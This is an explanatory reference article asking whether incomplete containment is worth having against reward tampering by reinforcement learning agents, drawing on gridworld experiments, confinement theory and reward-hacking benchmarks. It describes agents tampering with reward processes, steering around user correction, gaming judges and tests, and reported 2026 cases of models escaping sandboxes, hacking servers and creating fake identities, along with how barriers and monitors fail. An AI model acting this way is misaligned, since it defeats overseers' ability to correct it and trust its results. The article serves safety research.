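# Whether imperfect containment is worth having against reward tampering

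## What reward tampering and containment are

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its own reward. It concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adopts whatever behavior brings the largest total. Containment is any limit on what an agent can reach or do, including isolation, permission limits, and monitoring that can stop an action. Because the process that produces the reward is part of the same world as the agent, containment may leave some routes to it open, and the value of such incomplete containment is disputed.

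In the standard theory, a designer assigns a reward to each state of an environment, and the agent searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where the reward is zero until the game ends and then −1, 0 or 1 for a loss, draw or win. A few lines of code can compute this. Computing the reward for a warehouse robot or an office assistant takes much more, usually a mixture of sensors, code and human raters. The reward process is everything that turns what happens in the world into the reward the agent receives.

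The observed reward is what the agent receives, and the intended reward is what it would receive if the reward process worked as its designers meant. An agent that tampers raises its observed reward without a matching rise in the intended reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contains an earlier form of this distinction. Each of its small test environments has a visible reward and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that the researchers use to judge it. According to the documentation for the suite's code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the performance function exists only implicitly outside a test environment, in the behavior the designer wishes for, and neither the agent nor the designer has access to it. So nobody can directly measure the gap between observed and intended reward in a deployed system.

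### Where the reward process sits

Most reinforcement learning research assumes that the agent and its reward process are outside the environment and that nothing in the environment can alter them. The agent acts on the environment and receives reward through a channel that its actions cannot affect. This assumption is called the Cartesian framing, named after Descartes's separation of the mind from the physical world. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it acts on, and so is its reward process. The computer that calculates the reward is in a room somewhere, and the person who rates the agent reads messages that the agent may have written.

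Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, set the two pictures side by side and give the difference a formal shape. The usual premise, which they call the secure feedback assumption, is that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. Their own model drops it. At each step a supervisor supplies the true feedback, possibly in answer to a query from the agent, and the agent receives

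observed feedback = c(state of the world, query, true feedback)

where c is a "corruption function". If c hands on the true feedback unchanged in every state, the secure feedback assumption holds. If its output varies with the state, the agent can influence what it observes, since its actions change the state.

REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world built on this idea. The agent's task is to gather apples, but all feedback reaches it through physical objects. For instance, a pair of blocks stores the current reward as the difference between their positions, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. An agent trained to maximize the observed reward went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Another agent learned by imitating demonstrated actions, which also arrived through movable objects. It gathered apples and left the objects alone. A third, trained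 on advice about the value of each next action, gathered apples until it came close to a block, then picked the block up. These are qualitative observations on a single simple task, but they suggest that the kind of feedback an agent learns from matters, as well as its access to the reward process.

Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that many deployed systems came close to the Cartesian picture, because a simulator keeps the reward channel separate from the simulated world, and a robot often works in an area physically separate from the machines that calculate its reward. They expected this separation to become less typical as agents took on tasks for which people provide the feedback.

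### What an agent can tamper with

Everitt and Hutter distinguish three targets of reward tampering, one of which is the reward function, the program or human decision that assigns reward to what has happened. Some versions of the video game Super Mario have a bug that lets moves inside the game change the game's own program, including, in principle, the score. Everitt and Hutter also count a well-known rat experiment as a real case. Rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center pressed the button that stimulated it so much that they forgot to eat and sleep.

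An agent may also tamper with the feedback that trains its reward function. For many tasks nobody can write down a good reward function, so designers train one from human judgments and keep updating it while the agent acts, which is called online reward modeling. The agent may then get more reward by influencing those judgments. Everitt and Hutter imagine a robot that asks its user a leading question because rocks are easier to fetch than diamonds, and a city-management system that submits preferences on behalf of the citizens. They label another example "possibly real", in which a social network weakens its users' judgment until they like whatever it shows them. An agent may also prevent the user from giving feedback at all.

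The remaining target is the input to the reward function. An agent that glues a picture in front of its camera changes this input without changing the function or its training data.

The three kinds of tampering require protection in different places, though they may produce the same reward. Kumar and colleagues point out that altering a function is no different from altering its output at every step, if the observed feedback is the same.

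### Tampering and gaming

An agent can also collect undeserved reward without tampering. Everitt and Hutter use the term reward gaming for cases where the agent exploits a mistake or weakness in how the designers formulated the reward, without changing the formulation. DeepMind (2020) uses the similar term specification gaming for exploiting a loophole in the specification at the expense of the intended outcome, and attributes this behavior to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. In reward tampering, by contrast, the agent changes the objective to fit the world as it already is.

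Reward gaming and reward tampering can look similar, as in an example from Kumar and colleagues in which an AI system manages an economy and is rewarded according to a list of economic indicators. Any such list omits something important, and a system that sacrifices what is omitted is gaming the reward. If the system influences the survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not, it is tampering. Gaming is possible when the feedback is inaccurate, meaning that even a faithful signal fails to represent what the designers want, while tampering is possible when the feedback is insecure. Even a perfect barrier around the reward process would not prevent gaming, because the list would still omit something important.

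Reward tampering is harder to identify in observed behavior than to define. Kumar and colleagues can measure how far the value an agent reads differs from the value the supervisor supplied, but they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working. For example, a clumsy agent may knock a block over by accident.

### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

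Everitt and Hutter illustrate reward function tampering with a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. The board holds rocks and diamonds, which the agent can push, and a marked goal area. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each time step t the agent observes the reward

Rₜ = Θ(diamond) × (number of diamonds in the goal area) + Θ(rock) × (number of rocks in the goal area)

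The two parameters, written Θ, are tiles on the board. Each has a value of +1 or −1, which flips when the agent steps on the tile. The values that match what the user wants are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

In the paper's August 2019 version, both parameters start at the right values. DeepMind's implementation of that version has one diamond, three rocks and a goal area of four squares. An agent that delivers only the diamond and stays off the tiles collects an observed reward of 1 per time step, which matches the intended reward. If the agent first flips the rock parameter and then moves the diamond and all three rocks into the goal area, the observed reward is 4 while the intended reward is 1 − 3 = −2. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that a standard agent quickly discovered the tampering strategy when trained in a similar gridworld,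 where the agent changes the rule by pushing a word across the board. It earned more observed reward than an agent whose objective removed the reason to tamper, but collected far fewer diamonds.

In Everitt and Hutter's March 2021 revision, the reward process instead starts out wrongly rewarding rocks. The board now has one diamond and two rocks, and a user corrects the error. This correction is part of the reward process, and if it works as intended, the agent ends up with a reward for diamonds and a penalty for rocks. But a standard agent maximizes observed reward wherever that reward comes from, so it sets the reward parameters for both diamonds and rocks to +1 and collects everything. Its observed reward is 3, while its intended reward is −1.

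The following variation on that example is original to this reference, and later sections return to it. A wall now surrounds the parameter tiles, so the agent can no longer step on them. Both parameters start at +1. The user can still change them, and when the user meets the agent and sees what it collects, they set the rock parameter to −1. Once the objects are in place, the rewards per time step are as follows.

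| What the agent does | Rock parameter | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the user, delivers only the diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meets the user, delivers everything | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Avoids the user, delivers everything | +1 | 3 | −1 |

The wall stops the agent from undoing the user's correction by stepping on the rock tile again, as it could on the open board. Once corrected, the agent can do no better than deliver only the diamond. But it can still avoid correction altogether by keeping away from the user, which earns it 3 per time step, the same as it could earn with the tiles in reach.

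This small example includes both gaming and tampering. An agent that pushes rocks into the goal area before the user has noticed the error is gaming a reward function that is mistaken but intact. Once it steers around the user so that the error remains, it is tampering with the feedback that would have corrected the reward function.

### Containment, defense in depth and incentive design

A barrier is a particular containment measure, such as the wall, a read-only file or a blocked network. It isolates the agent from part of the reward process. Everitt and Hutter mention encrypting the reward function as another way to do this.

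Permission limits let the agent reach something but restrict what it can do there. Examples are a read-only file or, in the gridworld, parameter tiles that the agent could walk over but only the user could flip.

Monitoring means observing what the agent does, and it counts as containment when it can stop an action. Kumar and colleagues describe a detector that instructs the agent to end the episode (one run of the task) when it detects tampering. A log that someone reads a week later may be useful evidence, but it isn't containment because it can't stop the action. In the walled gridworld, a monitor could halt an agent that keeps turning away from the user, which the wall cannot do. To succeed, the monitor would have to recognize every form of avoidance, and Kumar and colleagues believe that the real world offers many more forms of tampering than their simulation.

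Defense in depth means using several protections so that safety survives the failure of some of them. The usual illustration is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents in complex organizations. Each protection, such as a wall or a monitor, is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and harm gets through only where holes in all the slices line up. Adding slices reduces the residual risk, which is the chance of harm that remains with all protections in place. How much it falls depends on whether the same circumstances tend to open holes in several slices at once.

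Incentive design means building the agent's objective or training so that tampering does not help it, for example by having the agent judge its plans by the reward function in force when it makes them. Everitt and colleagues present this as an alternative to protecting the reward function. In their gridworld, the reward function remains as easy to change as before, but the agent gains nothing by changing it.

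## The argument that restrictions cannot remove tampering, and whether it proves too much

Designers could try to prevent reward tampering by putting barriers between the agent and the reward process, without changing the agent's objective. The argument against this plan has four premises, which draw on points from Everitt and Hutter and from Kumar and colleagues.

1. The reward process is part of the world.
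2. A useful agent must be able to affect the world.
3. Designers cannot list every route from the agent's actions to its reward.
4. A sufficiently capable optimizer finds any route that pays better than the task.

If these premises are all true, a capable agent will sooner or later tamper despite any restrictions that leave it useful. But each is more plausible for some agents and tasks than for others.

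### Testing the premises

It is undisputed that the reward process is physically part of the world, but an agent can tamper with it only if the agent's actions can affect it. Kumar and colleagues accept that careful design can sometimes prevent this. In offline reinforcement learning, for example, the agent learns only from data that existed before it acts, so it has little or no opportunity to influence its own feedback. But they expect realistic deployments to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which would let the agent influence the next round of feedback.

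Separation is especially difficult when people provide the feedback. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that encourages its user to depend on addictive games, because the user's preferences then become easier to predict and satisfy. They also cite an experiment in which recommendation algorithms significantly changed how much users said they enjoyed films and jokes. The evidence for larger effects is weaker. Most of the large studies they cite found that such algorithms had only a mild effect on political polarization, and the studies disagreed about its direction.

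The claim that a useful agent must affect the world has exceptions, such as a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this example to argue that strict isolation could hold even a very capable system. The designers would remove the system's access to clocks, networks and randomness, and give it only inputs that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and different builders. A commenter replied that such a system would be much less useful than one with access to human knowledge.

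Most agents have more access than the Go program but still work under some limits. *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default limits on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what software can access. The commands can change files in the current project but cannot use the network. Blocking the network also prevents legitimate work, such as downloading software the project needs. The commands can still read most other files on the computer, some possibly sensitive, because a stricter rule would break many ordinary tasks.

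Access also tends to grow as agents become more useful. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), its AI model Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. The company would have rejected that level of access out of hand a year earlier.

How much such access matters for tampering depends on coupling, Kumar and colleagues' term for the overlap between what an agent needs for its task and what its feedback depends on. A robot that moves boxes has little need to talk to its supervisor, but an assistant must talk to the person who rates it. In the gridworld, the agent doesn't need the parameter tiles to move diamonds, so walling off those tiles doesn't hinder its task. But it does need to move around the board, which is enough to let it avoid the user.

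Designers almost certainly cannot list every route to the reward in a complicated system. Kumar and colleagues mention an assistant that enlarges the text on its user's screen, which looks harmless but could make parts of a feedback survey harder to notice. The computer scientist Butler Lampson raised a similar difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He thought it unlikely that any rigorous method could identify every channel through which information might leave even a moderately complex system.

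But an incomplete list does not prove that a route remains open. Designers can block everything by default and permit only what the task requires, as OpenAI does with network access. They then have to examine the permissions they granted, instead of anticipating every route. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a permitted action may have unexpected effects, as with the enlarged text.

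The least certain premise is that a capable agent will find any route to more reward. Everitt and Hutter argue that people can easily see how tampering would bring more reward, so there is no reason in principle why an advanced learning system could not see it too. But an agent has an incentive to tamper only if tampering brings more reward than doing the task. They note that an agent has nothing to gain from changing a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state.

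An agent also has to find a way to tamper before it can use it. In REALab, the simulated world where blocks store the reward, Kumar and colleagues had to adjust how far the blocks were from the apples. When the blocks were too far away, the agent did not explore enough to learn that it could tamper.

More recent agents search much further. The University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute developed SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can get out of a container, a common way of isolating software. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reported in March that leading models could exploit well-known weaknesses but failed against harder barriers, and did better with a larger budget for each attempt. As a precaution, the researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the software running on it.

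By August, the security company Trail of Bits had tested whether a virtual machine could contain an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's verdict that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough" to contain such an agent. The two tests used different models and conditions, so they don't show a trend. Still, only five months earlier, one group of researchers had relied on the same general kind of barrier as a backup.

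### Three conclusions

The argument could support any of three conclusions, which differ greatly in strength:

- Restrictions cannot remove every opportunity to tamper.
- Restrictions do not keep up with growing capability.
- Restrictions are worthless.

A barrier may be incomplete because it leaves open a route, but if that route is too difficult for any agent people ever build, growing capability makes no difference. A barrier that will fail against next year's agents may still stop this year's, so it is worth having until then.

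In the closing remarks of their March 2021 revision, Everitt and Hutter consider isolating or encrypting the reward process. They do not expect this to keep working indefinitely as agents improve, since "a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses". They do not prove this, and it is not among the paper's nine numbered claims, most of which follow from a diagram of causes and effects. Their wording also leaves room for some defenses to hold, and for others to hold for a long time.

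The remark explains why they turn to incentive design. An agent's capability matters less if it gains nothing by tampering, and they describe their designs as robust to reward tampering however capable the agent becomes. This holds only under their assumptions, which themselves include some isolation of the reward function.

Whether restrictions keep up with agents also depends on designers improving them. If a more capable agent can do everything a less capable one can, a fixed barrier cannot become harder to beat as agents improve. But designers do change barriers. Anthropic divides the risk of giving Claude more access into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. In May 2026 it reported that better safeguards and training had steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grew with capability.

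Events that summer made this reassurance harder to accept. According to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July that their models had broken out of a sandbox, reached the internet and hacked other companies' servers. In August, the AI Security Institute reported that agents had created fake online identities to gain improper access to real people and companies. These incidents all happened during security tests, so they do not show how often agents break out in ordinary use, but they are a reason not to rely on a company's own estimate that failures are becoming rarer.

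Loose wording can make a limited criticism of restrictions sound like a claim that they are worthless. Schneier introduces the Trail of Bits verdict with "It won't work", but in the passage he quotes, Trail of Bits only calls for a reassessment of sandbox quality and finds a standard virtual machine insufficient. A barrier that is insufficient by itself may still be useful alongside other protections. OpenAI takes this position on Codex. It acknowledges that harmful actions remain possible inside the sandbox, but keeps the restrictions because they prevent a large class of bad behavior. It relies on training to influence how the agent uses the access it still has.

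### The objection that the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something clearly false. If restrictions were worthless because they cannot remove every opportunity to tamper, door locks would be worthless too. A house is part of the world, its owner needs a way in, nobody can list every way to enter it, and a burglar who is skilled enough will find one. Yet people have good reason to lock their doors, because most burglars are less skilled than that and many will give up or go elsewhere.

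Encryption is an even better example. In principle, an attacker can break most ciphers by trying every key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a trillion keys per second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years. Every attacker knows about this method, but it is far too slow to be of any use.

Reactor containment, the structure around a nuclear reactor, also cannot withstand every conceivable accident, and nobody concludes that reactors should do without it. Some researchers use it as a model for AI. James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali propose Guillotine, a system for isolating powerful AI models. Guillotine has no outside network connection, enforces its limits in hardware and includes fail-safes. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research center that Mickens directs, likens Guillotine to reactor containment.

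A practical version of the objection appeared after the July breaches. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that the breach at OpenAI showed how easily agents can leave a poorly constructed sandbox. Sandboxes vary greatly in quality, and the weakest restrictions are ones that the software inside can ignore. The chief executive thinks the incident would have unfolded very differently in a properly configured sandbox.

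The article does not test this opinion, but the history of the incident partly supports it. In the essay *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, recounts that OpenAI had not fixed a weakness that had been public for weeks. However, the agents also used weaknesses that nobody had known about. Better configuration could not have removed those, though it might have limited the damage from them.

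The objection shows that a barrier is not worthless just because it is imperfect. But a barrier against an AI agent may still be less useful than a lock, a cipher or a reactor's containment, for several reasons.

### How an agent differs from a burglar or a reactor accident

An agent searches for weaknesses and adapts to what it finds, unlike a reactor accident. Burglars and codebreakers also search and adapt, so this reply counts only against the comparison with reactors. But Kumar and colleagues point out that agents may also tamper by accident while exploring. If the tampering brings more reward, training makes the agent more likely to do it again.

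They add that the search becomes shorter when an agent chooses among larger actions. For example, an agent that gives instructions to another program may start a long series of steps with a single instruction. Tampering that would be very hard to discover one small movement at a time may then take only one choice.

An agent may also get a great many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

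1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A barrier that stops 999 out of every 1,000 attempts (p = 0.001) has a 63% chance of failing at least once over 1,000 attempts and a more than 99% chance over 5,000. If the agent learns from its failures, p also increases as it keeps trying. The agents at OpenAI had time to search. Green writes that they began looking for a way onto the internet in about April 2026 and had found one by late May.

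By the same formula, a weak barrier can work well if attempts are limited. A thief guessing a four-digit bank card code has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success if the machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses. Without this limit, the thief could try every code within about a day. Monitoring can similarly limit attempts by stopping an agent after it fails to get past a barrier.

Another reply is that a single successful act of tampering may be irreversible. Everitt and Hutter explain that designers cannot, in general, discourage tampering by having the reward function penalize it afterwards, because once the agent has replaced the reward function, the original can no longer impose the penalty.

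However, some tampering is temporary. In REALab, moving one of the two blocks that store the reward corrupts it temporarily, while moving the other corrupts it permanently. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large and lasting changes may be easier to restrict in advance, although an agent also has more to gain from them. Irreversible failures also occur outside AI, and people still try to prevent them. For example, people encrypt their messages even though a secret can't be made secret again once it is published.

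The most serious difference is that tampering can corrupt the evidence that it happened. A homeowner can see a broken window, but designers who judge an agent by its observed reward see only that the reward has gone up, as it would if the agent had become better at its task. Lampson noticed a similar asymmetry in 1973. A customer can point to the incorrect results when a program does poor work, but a program that leaks the customer's data generally leaves no sign of the leak.

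Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI system that runs a trading firm and subtly changes how the firm calculates its profit. The owners could check the figures by regularly selling everything the firm holds, and might find that assets reported as worth $1 million sell for only $10. But regular sales would be costly, so the firm loses a great deal of money before anybody notices. Hidden failures also make the barrier harder to improve, because engineers learn to build better locks, ciphers and reactors by studying how earlier ones failed.

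Tampering sometimes leaves visible traces, but people do not always act on them. According to Green, a team at OpenAI noticed suspicious activity by an agent in late May but did not act until early July, when the agents' activity crashed a system. The team learned that something was wrong without relying on the agents' reward. This is a reason to keep records that the agent cannot alter and that are not used to calculate the reward.

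The conditions these replies identify make a barrier less valuable, but not worthless. A barrier is still useful, in much the same way as a lock, if the agent gets few attempts and people can see when it succeeds and repair the damage. The claim that restrictions cannot remove every opportunity to tamper holds for tasks in which the agent must deal with the people or systems that determine its reward, but not for a Go program in isolation. It is also reasonable to expect that restrictions will not keep up with capability, especially if they stay the same, though this is less certain when designers keep improving them.

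### Lampson's confinement problem

Two results from computer science may seem to turn this expectation into a proof. One is Lampson's work on the confinement problem, in which a customer runs a program owned by someone else on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to that owner. Confinement concerns information leaving a program, while reward tampering concerns influence on a reward, but both require designers to control the channels between a program and the things outside it.

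Lampson gave a rule that guarantees confinement, so he did not prove that confinement is impossible. The rule is total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program. He considered this quite impractical, because ordinary programs depend on the operating system for things like storage, input and output. He therefore allowed the program to call others that were either confined in the same way or trustworthy. The operating system itself would have to be trustworthy.

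Preventing leaks is difficult because an operating system offers many channels. Lampson sorted them into three categories. A program can leave data in storage that another program reads later. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, whose amount could encode a little of the customer's data. Or it can use a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication. For example, it can send information by changing the computer's speed, which another program observes.

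Lampson argued that designers could nonetheless write a trustworthy operating system by identifying and blocking every channel. He had no rigorous way to find them all, so for the sake of argument he treated his own short list of examples as complete. He considered most storage channels fairly straightforward to block. For the legitimate and covert channels, the customer would determine in advance everything the program puts into them, and the operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. If enforcement took too many resources, the customer could accept some leakage and limit how much information gets out.

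Later work also weighed security against performance. Lecture notes from Purdue University summarize a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. To stop programs from signaling through timing, the system would have to show each user a clock that depended only on that user's own activity. It was unclear whether this was possible, since users can also tell the time without the computer.

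Lampson's method does not fully apply to reward tampering. An assistant's answers are a legitimate channel to the person who rates them. To block this channel with his method, the user would have to determine the answers in advance, and would then not need the assistant. Designers can narrow the channel, for instance by allowing only yes or no answers, but they cannot close it without giving up the task.

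### The undecidability of harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). Superintelligence here means a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans.

The argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and input. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

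Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether there could be a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly decides whether program R with input D will harm humans. They show that there cannot be:

1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs without access to the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T stops, carries out an action that harms humans.
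3. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T stops.
4. If the procedure Harm existed, applying it to HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible.

They then define containment as a control strategy that stops a program from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy would need the procedure Harm, so they conclude that containment is incomputable, meaning that no program can carry it out correctly in every case. This step also assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program and has at least one way to harm people.

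This kind of containment is much more demanding than Lampson's confinement. Lampson wanted to confine arbitrary programs without having to predict what they would do, and he accepted that some useful programs would stop working. Alfonseca and colleagues require a strategy that permits every harmless program, so a box that blocks everything does not count as containment. Their proof also assumes that T is isolated well enough that it cannot harm anyone while it runs. The theorem limits how well anyone can predict what programs will do, but it does not show that every barrier can be breached.

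### Guarantees for a restricted class

A problem is undecidable if no single procedure gives the right answer in every case, but some procedure may still be right about every program in a smaller class. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the example of busy beavers. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, on a very simple type of machine with a fixed number of internal states. No procedure can identify busy beavers for every number of states. But mathematicians had already identified them for up to four states when the paper appeared, and an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case in 2024.

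The walled gridworld is also one of the systems that a computer can check completely. Suppose the board has 25 squares. Its state consists of the positions of the agent, the diamond and the two rocks, and the values of the two reward parameters, so there are at most 25⁴ × 2² = 1,562,500 states. A program can start from the initial state, follow every possible move, and list every state that the agent can bring about. It is certain to finish because the number of states is finite.

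If no state on the list has the agent standing on a parameter tile, the wall blocks that route however capable the agent is, because the program checks every possible move. The list would also contain states in which all the rocks are in the goal area and the rock parameter is still +1, so the same check would show that the agent can still avoid the user.

For larger systems, designers can use a checker that approves a program only if it finds a proof that the program is safe. Its only mistakes are rejecting some safe programs. The halting problem does not rule out such a checker, because it does not have to recognize every safe program.

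Designers can also verify the barrier instead of the agent. The agent may be too complicated to predict, but the barrier can be a small component that lets the agent read a file and refuses every request to change it. Engineers do not need to know which requests the agent will make to prove that this component works correctly.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs, works for highly restricted classes of programs, and that engineers use it in areas such as train scheduling. They reject it for superintelligence because such a machine would take the state of the world as its input, which they consider unavoidable if it is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This judgment about what a useful machine requires does not follow from the theorem. It is also a stronger objection to verifying the agent than to verifying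 a small barrier around part of the reward process.

They also note that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that these will not cause a catastrophe. They think it is not obvious whether this practical safety would extend to superintelligence, and that computability theory cannot settle the question.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws a broader conclusion in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which aims to prove that nobody can have complete control and safety with 100% certainty. One step in the argument uses the order "Disobey!", which an AI system cannot obey without disobeying it. This shows that no system can follow every conceivable order, but it is irrelevant to how reliably a system follows ordinary ones. Yampolskiy allows that a system that balances control and autonomy could be very beneficial and carry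 only limited risk.

His earlier paper, *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), argues that whatever checks a proof may itself contain an error, so it needs checking too, and so on without end. More computing effort makes an error less likely but never rules it out. This argument does apply to restricted guarantees.

In practice, the greater difficulty may be that a guarantee covers only what the designers included in their model. In the gridworld check, the user always corrects the reward after meeting the agent. If an agent could talk a real user out of the correction, the 1,562,500 states would not include that outcome.

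## What raising the cost of tampering changes

A barrier that leaves open a route to the reward process can still make that route harder to use. An agent that compares tampering with doing the task may then expect to gain less from tampering and choose the task. The agent may also be less likely to discover tampering during training, and if it doesn't, it never learns that tampering is rewarded. And if the agent chooses from several actions it has generated, it may be less likely to choose one that tampers.

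A barrier can have one of these effects without the others. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, suppose the designers move the parameter tiles to a far corner of the board. An agent that wanders at random while it learns will step on them much less often. But an agent that has already learned what the tiles do needs only a few extra moves to reach them, so it still gains almost as much from tampering.

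### Choosing between tampering and the task

An agent that can predict the results of its actions may compare what it expects to earn by tampering with what it expects to earn from the task. Let s be the chance that an attempt to tamper succeeds, B the return if it succeeds, F the return if it fails, c the cost of trying, and V the return from the task. The agent tampers if

sB + (1 − s)F − c > V

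A barrier can lower s or raise c. The table shows invented cases, all with F = 0, c = 5 and V = 60.

| Chance of success (s) | Return from success (B) | Expected return from tampering | Does the agent tamper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 85 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 100 | 45 | No |
| 0.7 | 100 | 65 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 4,995 | Yes |

When B is 100, tampering is worthwhile for the agent only if its chance of success, s, is above 0.65. Lowering s from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore stops the tampering, but if the agent later becomes skilled enough to succeed 70% of the time, tampering is worthwhile again even though the barrier is no weaker. When B is 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.0065, so a barrier would have to stop more than 99% of attempts to make any difference.

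The size of B depends partly on how the designers calculate the reward. If the reward has no upper limit, an agent that can write its own reward can make B enormous. Suppose the designers cap the return at 100, the agent already earns 95 from the task, and tampering reduces its return by 5. Even an attempt certain to succeed would leave the agent with 100 − 5 = 95, so it would gain nothing. The cap works only if the agent cannot change it.

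These cases also assume that a failed attempt earns nothing. If the agent can fail, return to the task and still earn 60, then F = 60 and tampering has the higher expected reward whenever s is above 0.125. The barrier that lets half of all attempts through would no longer deter the agent. Ending the episode after a failed attempt makes the same barrier much more effective, even if the designers learn nothing from detecting the attempt. Control protocols, which are procedures for using AI models that may be working against their developers, use restrictions and monitoring to make tampering less rewarding.

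The agent's choice depends on its own estimate of s. It will keep trying to get past a barrier it underestimates, and it may leave a weak barrier alone if it thinks the barrier is stronger than it is.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested how AI models respond when shortcuts become harder to use. Reward hacking is a common term for both gaming and tampering. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through a service's records, in an environment where they could cheat. The ordinary version kept the grading scripts in the same workspace as the agent's files, as public tests commonly do. The hardened version protected those scripts, restricted which files the agent could read, and checked individual steps.

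Hardening reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. The success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. No single measure reduced exploits as much as the full set. Protecting the evaluation reduced them by 41.5% when used alone, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%.

Thaman also made the tasks harder to solve honestly without changing the opportunities to cheat. An honest solution then took a median of 23 tool-use steps, up from 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs, though each increase is too small to be reliable on its own. In terms of the condition above, V fell while the return from cheating stayed the same, so a barrier strong enough for easy tasks may be too weak for hard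 ones.

This is better evidence about cheating in general than about tampering. Over half of the exploits involved using answers the agent was not supposed to consult or skipping required steps, whereas tampering in Thaman's sense means changing the code or settings used for evaluation. The experiment also doesn't show that the models weigh returns according to the formula, although some of their written reasoning resembles it. Models that showed their reasoning gave an explicit justification for 72% of their exploits, often that the shortcut was more efficient. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models improve, unless designers keep developing it.

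### Discovering tampering during training

Suppose that an agent learning by trial and error tampers by accident in any given episode with probability ε, and that it trains for N episodes. As with repeated attempts to get past a barrier, the chance that it tampers at least once, if the episodes are independent, is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

As an invented example, suppose the chance of accidental tampering in each episode, ε, is 1 in 10,000, and the number of episodes, N, is 10,000. The chance of at least one tampering episode is then 63%. A barrier that makes accidental tampering a hundred times rarer reduces this to 1%, but if the designers also train the agent for a hundred times as many episodes, it returns to 63%. The chance depends on the product εN, which is the expected number of tampering episodes. A barrier of this type therefore allows a fixed multiple of training at the same risk. If training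 runs grew tenfold every year, also an invented figure, two years of growth would offset a hundredfold reduction in ε.

Without any barrier, an agent can discover tampering almost immediately. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes experiments in which simulated agents had to learn a task involving a locked door. Some of them had an extra action that reset their reward signal without penalty. An agent acting at random would choose it about once every seven steps. All 20 agents without this action solved the task, but only 4 of the 20 with it did, and the average measure of learning fell from 0.829 to 0.136.

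However, discovering an exploit once is often not enough for an agent to learn to use it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with other language models judging its answers. The judges accepted some answers that contained no mathematics. Exploiting these answers was gaming rather than tampering, because the judges were faulty but intact. The model still had to discover them, as it would have to discover tampering. In one run it produced five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit them.

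To study the process in a reasonable time, the researchers first fine-tuned the model to give worthless answers more often. They then multiplied how often it produced each type of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted that type. This gave the type's exposure, the number of rewards it was expected to earn per training step. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the type it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure before training. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that type in 6 of the 12.

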